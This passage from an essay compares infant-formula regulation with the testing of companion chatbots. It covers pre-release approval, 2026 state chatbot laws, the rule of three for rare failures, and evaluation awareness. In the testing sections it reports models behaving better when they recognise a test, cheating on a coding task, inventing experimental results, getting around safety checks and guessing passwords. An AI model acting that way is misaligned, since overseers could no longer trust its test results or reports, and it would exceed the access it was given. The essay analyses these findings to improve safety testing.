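A human service can also decline while it is still open, if the people who provide it lose their skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months afterwards.

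A difference of 6 percentage points among about 1,400 patients is unlikely to be due to chance. It could have a cause other than AI, because the study did not randomly assign patients, and those examined without AI after it was introduced may have differed from those examined before. But the result is plausible, and it appeared within months in experienced doctors.

We can infer little about carers from the size of the effect, because spotting a growth on a screen is not much like comforting a frightened caller. Researchers could test carers in the same way, by having counsellors who normally work with AI handle some conversations without it and asking independent judges to rate the recordings. For the ratings to be useful, the organisation would also need to have recorded conversations before it adopted the AI.

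Skill disappears much faster when a service closes. After NEDA closed its helpline, the staff and volunteers kept their skills but were no longer there to use them or train others. Similarly, when doctors in English hospitals wanted wet nurses again in the 1920s, they could hardly find any. Recruiting and training 200 volunteers is quicker than rebuilding a whole trade, provided somebody still has the money and knows how the service worked.

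### Proof before release, or a comparison with nothing

A Brookings commentary argues that governments should treat companion chatbots as a public health matter. It says that a new drug takes about nine years to reach the American market and a medical device about seven, because the maker must show that it is safe and effective, while information technology reaches the public with hardly any scrutiny. Companion chatbots are sold as technology, but the commentary argues that they pose health risks because they can lack safeguards, are designed to keep people talking, and may replace friendships that teenagers need to learn from. It concludes that regulators should be able to keep minors away from them, as they keep harmful medical products off the market.

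The commentary states the harms with more certainty than the evidence allows, and it acknowledges that studies of companion chatbots "are just emerging". This does not defeat its argument, because the purpose of testing before release is to make the maker find out whether a product is harmful, instead of leaving families and researchers to discover the harm later.

Its opponents reply that waiting also does harm. Chan et al. (2022) note that fewer than 20 percent of people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment. For the rest, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help, so a chatbot can be worth having even if it is much worse than a good therapist. Suppose that 10 percent of high-risk women would develop an eating disorder within six months. If the original Tessa chatbot improved their odds of staying well as much as it did in its trial, that figure would fall to about 5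 percent. That would be 50 fewer cases for every 1,000 women, or between 20 and 70 allowing for the trial's margin of error. A rule that delayed such a chatbot for nine years would allow preventable cases to occur, though nobody could identify which women the chatbot would have helped.

Defenders of formula made the same argument, and it does justify a substitute for people who have nothing better, but only for them. NEDA's callers had a helpline, and at least four in five of the young people with AI companions had a close friend. The argument is also circular if the human service closed because of the chatbot, since the chatbot then created the need that is supposed to justify it. Similarly, Nestlé could truthfully have said that an infant without breast milk needed formula, even where free samples in the maternity ward had caused the lack of breast milk.

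The right comparison depends on how an organisation uses the chatbot. If it offers one to people on a waiting list, it is fair to compare the chatbot with waiting. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this kind, in which people waiting for eating disorder treatment used a chatbot that follows fixed rules. If an organisation wants to replace a helpline with a chatbot, it should compare the two. NEDA could have done this fairly easily by sending every second person to Tessa for a few weeks, with a volunteer ready to take over.

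The choice is also less stark than the figure of nine years suggests. The trials of Therabot and of giving up AI lasted weeks, and Tessa's lasted six months. Short trials miss slow or rare harms, but they can detect a chatbot that makes its users worse off on average. However, companies change their software far more often than drug makers change a pill, so an approval would be worth little unless later versions needed approval too, as Tessa's upgrade showed.

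### Rules in late 2026

In the United States, most of the new rules come from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Congress has passed no comparable law, though a proposed one, the GUARD Act, would ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18. President Trump has warned the states not to regulate AI.

In September 2026, California's governor signed a law named after Adam Raine. It limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires built-in mental health resources (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents, and companies that fail to act could be liable. OpenAI supported the law. Developers must also assess the risks to children, show how they addressed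 them and undergo an independent audit, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

Alerting parents could save lives, but whether it does depends on how accurately the software detects danger. If one young user in 1,000 is in danger in a given month, software that flags 90 percent of those in danger and 1 percent of the others will send about eleven false alarms for every real one. Parents may start to ignore the alerts, and some teenagers may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts to anyone.

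New York's law, signed in October, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with children. A chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions or that it has a real relationship with the child, flatter the child, or encourage secrecy. The state's attorney general can sue developers for damages and ask a court to shut down the chatbot. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said several terms are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

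Many laws and bills also require a chatbot to remind users regularly that it isn't human. The reminder is honest and easy to provide, but like the labels that declared condensed skimmed milk unfit for infants, it warns people without giving them an alternative. It may help a teenager who has a friend to call instead, but it does much less for one who already knows that the chatbot is a machine and has nobody else to talk to.

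California's audit is closer to American formula law because someone other than the developer has to check compliance with the law. But a company can comply fully without knowing whether children who use its chatbot become lonelier than those who don't. The formula rules also require a manufacturer to feed the product to infants and weigh them.

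## Testing a formula and testing an AI system

American law requires formula manufacturers to measure 30 nutrients in every batch and to weigh infants who drink a new product. It requires nothing so specific for chatbots. A developer might reply that the comparison is unfair because nobody can test an AI system's behaviour as thoroughly as anyone can test a food. There is a good deal of truth in this for modern formula, but much less for the formula that Liebig and his rivals sold.

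### A fixed powder and an open-ended conversation

The tins in a well-mixed batch of formula all hold nearly the same food, so a chemist who measures the chloride in a few of them knows roughly how much every infant will get. A chatbot's reply depends on what the user types and on everything earlier in the conversation. The software also usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer in a test and a bad one the next day. Testers cannot try every input. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different 20-word messages, and although nearly all of these would be nonsense, the sensible ones would still be far too many to check.

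In one way a model is easier to test than a powder. All copies of one version are identical, so a fault cannot be confined to a few of them, as a clump of bacteria can be confined to one part of a ten-tonne batch. The users vary, though, and so does the software that each company puts around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the tests the company ran before releasing its model Claude Fable 5.1 in September. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model on its own behaved appropriately throughout in 60 percent of cases. In Anthropic's own app, which gives the model standing instructions about such conversations, it did so in 94 percent. Other companies build products on the same model and may leave those instructions out. The same model can therefore be safer in one app than in another, just as the same powder was safer in homes with clean water.

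The chemist also doesn't have to wait for an infant to fall ill. Manufacturers know the minimum amount of chloride a formula needs, and a formula with too little is dangerous for any infant who lives on it. Nobody knows of a quantity inside a chatbot that must stay above some level for its advice to be safe, so testers have to hold conversations and count the bad replies. Finding rare failures this way takes a very large number of conversations.

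### The rule of three

Suppose testers hold *n* conversations with a chatbot and see no serious failure. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in any of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and the upper limit is about 3/*n*. If the failure rate were higher than that, more than 95 percent of such tests would produce at least one failure.

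Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) traces it to papers from 1981 and 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, who may think an operation is safe only because they have not yet had a disaster. They advised using it for more than 30 patients. At 30, the rule gives a limit of 10 percent and the exact limit is 9.5 percent, which is close enough for most purposes.

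To show that a chatbot fails less than once in a million conversations, testers therefore need about three million conversations without a failure. Even at that rate, the largest services would have many failures. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. The last column below assumes that each user has one conversation a week.

| Conversations without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a week at that limit |
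|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 72 million |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 36,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,200 |

These are the worst rates that the tests would not rule out, and the true rates could be far lower. But published tests of sensitive conversations often fall near the top of the table. Fable 5, the version before Fable 5.1, scored 100 percent in Anthropic's app on simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The margins of error on the other scores suggest that each comes from roughly 50 conversations. A perfect score on 50 conversations is compatible with a true failure rate of one in 17.

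A model that only just meets the standard would also usually fail the test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, three million conversations will include at least one failure 95 percent of the time. The model needs a true rate of about one in 13 million to have an 80 percent chance of no failures. If testers see one failure, they need about 4.7 million conversations in total to establish the same limit.

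The same arithmetic applies to formula. If none of the 60 infants on a new formula in a growth study becomes seriously ill, the rate of serious illness could still be 5 percent. A trial of three million infants would require most of the babies born in the United States in a year. Manufacturers can rely on a study of 60 because they know so much about what infants need that they can settle most of the questions a larger trial would address by measuring the formula's nutrients.

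Testers of a chatbot can save trials in a similar way if they know where failures are likely. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 touches on self-harm, and all of the dangerous replies occur in those conversations. An overall rate of one failure per million conversations then means one failure per 1,000 conversations about self-harm, and about 3,000 of those are enough to test for it. This makes testing manageable for dangers that somebody has already thought of, but testers still need millions of conversations to find unexpected ones. Similarly, formula makers who tested carefully for nutrients still missed a toxin in an added oil.

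### Why the trials have to resemble real use

At ten cents each, three million simulated conversations would cost a developer $300,000, which is little for a company with a billion users. But the rule of three holds only if the conversations are a fair sample of real ones, and that is much harder to arrange.

Suppose the test leaves out one kind of conversation, which makes up 1 percent of real use, and the chatbot fails in one of every 1,000 such conversations. Those failures alone come to 10 per million of all conversations. That is ten times the limit that three million trials without a failure seemed to establish, or 12,000 failures a week instead of 1,200. More trials of the same kind would not reveal any of them.

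Long conversations are the clearest example. When Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 single messages that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm, 99.3 percent of its replies were harmless. In whole conversations, the success rate was 60 percent. Both tests used the model without the app's instructions. A long conversation offers more chances to go wrong, but if each reply had an independent 0.7 percent chance of failing, it would take more than 70 replies to bring the success rate down to 60 percent. The graders may also have been stricter about whole conversations. But in other sensitive areas, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier, which single-message tests cannot detect.

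The failures were milder than one would guess from the score. The reviewers mainly objected that the model tended to acknowledge that self-harm can bring relief, though the same replies discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human help. Still, someone who saw only the single-message score would have thought the model nearly perfect.

Anthropic also ran a broader audit of about 4,100 sessions, in which one AI model investigated another in simulated scenarios and a third scored the results. Anthropic notes that the scenarios differ from real use, that most of the sessions are in English, and that few of the interactions are very long. The audit is least likely to represent users such as a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year, perhaps in Polish or Arabic.

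An AI model also plays the user in these conversations, following a description written by Anthropic's experts. Real people in distress may be vaguer than the simulated user, hide what they are thinking, or return to the subject three weeks later. Other AI models then grade the replies. If a grader misses half of the failures, testers need twice as many conversations with no detected failures to support the same upper limit on the failure rate. No number of conversations can support a limit for a kind of failure that the grader always misses.

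Above all, a simulated user has no life outside the test, so it cannot become lonelier, stop calling a friend or recover from depression. Testers can check whether the replies were suitable, just as they can check a formula's composition. Both kinds of test can reveal a known fault, but somebody still has to follow real people to find out how the product affects them.

### Models that recognise a test

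Measuring the protein in milk does not change the milk, although dealers cheated the test by adding melamine beforehand. An AI model may be able to tell a test from real use, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently in the test.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, and the newest model from each of the three large American developers in the study did better than its predecessors. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government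 body that tests AI models.

The models answered because somebody asked them, so their answers don't show whether they think about being tested at other times, or whether they act on it. Some evidence on the first question comes from what models write while they work. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of tests where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that in all of them it differed between prompts from tests and prompts from real use.

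One of Anthropic's examples resembles the work of a carer. In a simulated scenario, Fable 5.1's model talked for many months, in the story, to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly suggesting that they turn to a therapist and the people in their life. Neither side mentioned a test until much later, when the model briefly wondered whether the conversation was a role-play. But a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words had described the conversation as a graded exercise at several earlier points. The test cannot show whether the model would have treated a real dependent user just as well, because it may have behaved well only for the grader.

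AI models that recognise a test do not always change their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave only slightly differently when they say they are being tested. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because it seemed to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator was right to be cautious, since a small average effect across some models is weak evidence about a particular new one.

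The newest Claude model may be an exception to the reassuring result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes a coding task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also covers only one coding task, so it is weak evidence about how the model treats a lonely user. But if the pattern is general, tests that the model recognises will make it look much more honest than it is.

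cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's own figures for this model. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse. This is a fair complaint, because the direction matters. A model that behaves better in tests makes a product look too safe. Anthropic also found cases in which an early version of Fable 5.1 internally treated a scenario as a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Anthropic does not say why it complied. If a model complies only because it thinks nothing is real, the test makes a product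 look more dangerous than it is.

The rule of three shows how the first kind of error weakens the evidence. If a model recognises a share *a* of *n* test conversations and behaves perfectly in those, only the remaining (1 − *a*)*n* are informative, and the upper limit becomes 3/((1 − *a*)*n*). If it recognises 90 percent of them, testers need 30 million conversations to show that the rate is below one in a million. If it recognises all of them, testers cannot use this method to put a limit on the rate.

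Testers have some remedies. They can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by continuing real conversations, although Anthropic says it does this sparingly. They can tell the model that it is in a test and measure how much changes, as peralice did. Researchers also trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. A developer can also compare the rate of bad replies in tests with the rate in actual use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 models with openly available weights, adds that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

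### Looking inside the product

Someone who understands how a product works needs fewer trials to test it. Statisticians can include such knowledge in their calculations as a prior, which is the main subject of the paper by Winkler and colleagues. A manufacturer who measures all 30 nutrients in a new batch of formula already has strong reason to expect that infants fed on it will be healthy. AI developers know much less about how their models work.

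They are beginning to acquire it. The tool that described the emotional support conversation as a graded exercise also described a passage by an early version of the model as an invented account of an experiment. The model had written two strategies for a computer game and claimed that one of them "wins decisively" in its runs, but it had not run anything. A tester who could rely on such descriptions would not need to check every claim independently.

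But Anthropic mostly applied the tool to conversations that its monitoring had already flagged, and the tool is a trained model that can be wrong. Simpler methods are even weaker. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that the best measurements of internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with scores above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A chloride test with similar accuracy would be useless. There is also no agreed amount of anything for a test of an AI system's internal activity to measure.

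The science of testing AI systems is at about the stage milk chemistry had reached in the 1860s, when chemists still disagreed about the protein in human milk and did not know about vitamins. AI researchers also report that different methods of detecting evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, give conflicting results. Scurvy was hard to foresee because nobody knew that infants needed vitamin C. There may be a similarly unknown requirement for AI, and nobody can say how likely that is.

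### Who tests AI models

Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 itself. It also considered the work of outside testers, including the nonprofit evaluator METR, whose findings on AI research and development agreed with its own. Formula manufacturers also test their own batches, but American law specifies what they must measure and sets the limits, and government inspectors can enter their factories without being invited.

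Outside testers depend more on the developer for access to an unreleased AI model than formula inspectors do on the manufacturer for access to a batch. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, despite having worked with the institute before. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. For the next version, released in November, Anthropic's report included sections on work by both METR and the institute, according to the contents of Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. So outside testing resumed, or at least was reported again, within about two months.

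The US government has started to set dates for outside checks. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed that by 31 December they would hire external auditors, form internal teams to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by then.

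Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The checks are also narrow. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the aim of ensuring that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is worth checking, but an auditor could do it well without learning whether a companion chatbot makes teenagers lonelier.

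### What AI testers can do that Liebig could not

Liebig could find out how newborns tolerated his food only by feeding it to them. Testers can send a chatbot thousands of messages from imaginary people in despair without endangering anyone. They can also test long-term effects quickly. Scurvy took most of a year to appear in infants, but Anthropic's simulated user grew dependent over many simulated months, which probably took a computer hours at most to run.

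Correcting a fault in an AI system can be equally quick, whereas a formula manufacturer usually has to destroy a finished batch that turns out to be faulty. After Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 described self-harm as a source of relief, the company added a warning against this to the app's instructions before launch, which partly solved the problem. The app's instructions on eating disorders also direct users to a working helpline instead of the one that NEDA closed.

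Once a chatbot is in use, the company can keep an exact record of what the chatbot told each user. The doctors who surveyed scurvy in 1898 had to write to colleagues, sometimes twice, to ask what sick babies had been eating. Logs can also reveal problems too rare for tests to catch. Anthropic monitored its model's work inside the company and found that the model got around safety checks in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. A random sample of 4,100 conversations would miss a fault that rare about two times in three. But somebody has to look at the logs, and people who confide in a chatbot may not want a company's staff or software to search their conversations.

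The most powerful advantage is that a company can combine logs with randomisation. Suppose OpenAI gave a new version of ChatGPT to a random 1 percent of its users for a week. At one conversation each, these 12 million people would supply four times the three million conversations that the rule of three requires. The conversations would be real, so the test would automatically meet the condition that is so hard to meet with simulations. If one conversation in a million failed, there would be about 12 failures, and the company could stop there instead of releasing a version that would cause 1,200 a week among all users. But real people take part in the experiment, so it makes sense to run the simulations first.

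With groups of that size, a company could in principle even study suicide. At the world rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, 12 million users would include about 1,080 suicides in a year. Comparing them with 12 million users who kept the old version for that year would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 12 percent in the suicide rate. No formula manufacturer has ever been able to consider a trial on this scale. However, the company would have difficulty learning who had died, because it would have to match accounts to death registers, and few users would welcome that. The trial would also measure only the difference between two versions. A comparison with people who used no chatbot would be a better way to judge whether chatbots are dangerous.

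A company can also withdraw a chatbot within hours if it runs on the company's own computers, whereas some shops still had ByHeart formula on the shelves a month after its recall. This advantage disappears if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because people can keep running their downloaded copies, just as a family can keep using a tin it has already bought. A sudden withdrawal can also hurt people who rely on the service, as the closure of the Abbott plant hurt families who relied on its formula.

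| | Formula in the 1860s | Formula today | AI systems today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring known requirements | Wrong figures for protein, and vitamins unknown | 30 nutrients in every batch | No agreed internal measure |
| Testing without risk to users | Very little | Chemical tests and feeding studies in rats | Simulated users |
| Controlled trials | Feasible, but makers seldom ran them | Growth study for a new formula | Feasible at very large scale, seldom required |
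| Information from actual use | Doctors' impressions and testimonials | Complaints and disease reports | Complete logs, if the company checks them |
| Withdrawal | No system | Recall over days or weeks | Hours, unless people have downloaded the model |

The first row decisively favours modern formula and is the strongest reason to think formula is easier to test than AI. But the knowledge behind modern formula came slowly, and partly from infants who had fallen ill. Compared with formula makers in the 1860s, AI developers are better placed in every row except perhaps the first, where both lack the essential knowledge. Liebig's contemporaries could at least have run a controlled trial, and AI developers can run one with far less danger to the participants.

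So the difficulty of testing is a poor excuse for skipping easy tests. A single conversation was enough to expose Tessa's failure, without three million trials or any understanding of the model's internal activity.

### One fault, many users

A careless wet nurse harmed one or two infants, but a faulty batch of formula can harm thousands, and so can a faulty AI model. This difference in scale matters even if the average harm is the same.

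If 10,000 infants each have their own nurse, and each nurse has a 1 percent chance per year of making a fatal mistake, about 100 infants die each year, almost always between 80 and 120. If all 10,000 instead live on one formula, which has a 1 percent chance per year of a fault that kills every infant on it, the long-run average is still 100 deaths a year, but most years have none and about one year in 100 has 10,000.

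A good record is much less reassuring in the second case. Ten years with no deaths from the formula cover 100,000 infant-years but count as only ten trials, because all the infants would share any fault in the formula. By the exact version of the rule of three, ten clean trials are consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 26 percent each year. Similarly, a new version of a chatbot used by a hundred million people is only one trial of whether the developer has introduced a serious fault, however many conversations those people have with it.

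Switching to another product helps only if it does not share the fault. In the cereulide case, eight companies had to recall formula because of one contaminated oil. Anthropic's models also shared a fault, though in a setting far from caring. When a test gave them a login screen and no password, every Claude model on the market tried to guess one in every attempt. Anthropic traced this to training exercises that had rewarded such guesses. It had checked the exercises beforehand, but with older models that were not capable enough to find the loopholes. An organisation that had kept an older Claude model in reserve would have found the same fault in it.

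Human failures are not always independent either. At the Dublin Foundling Hospital, where one woman sometimes breastfed five infants, the nurses' failures had a common cause, the way the hospital was run. Such crowding could kill as many infants as a bad batch of formula. But it did not reduce the milk of nurses who worked for families outside the hospital.

Shared faults are easier to find and correct. Investigators linked 15 cases of botulism to one small brand of formula, whereas 15 infants who starved with different nurses would have looked like unrelated cases. A city that wanted better wet nurses had to inspect thousands of women, and Paris spent more than a century trying. The operator of a chatbot can correct a fault for every user in a day, but it can also introduce one just as quickly, as Cass did when it added generative AI to Tessa.
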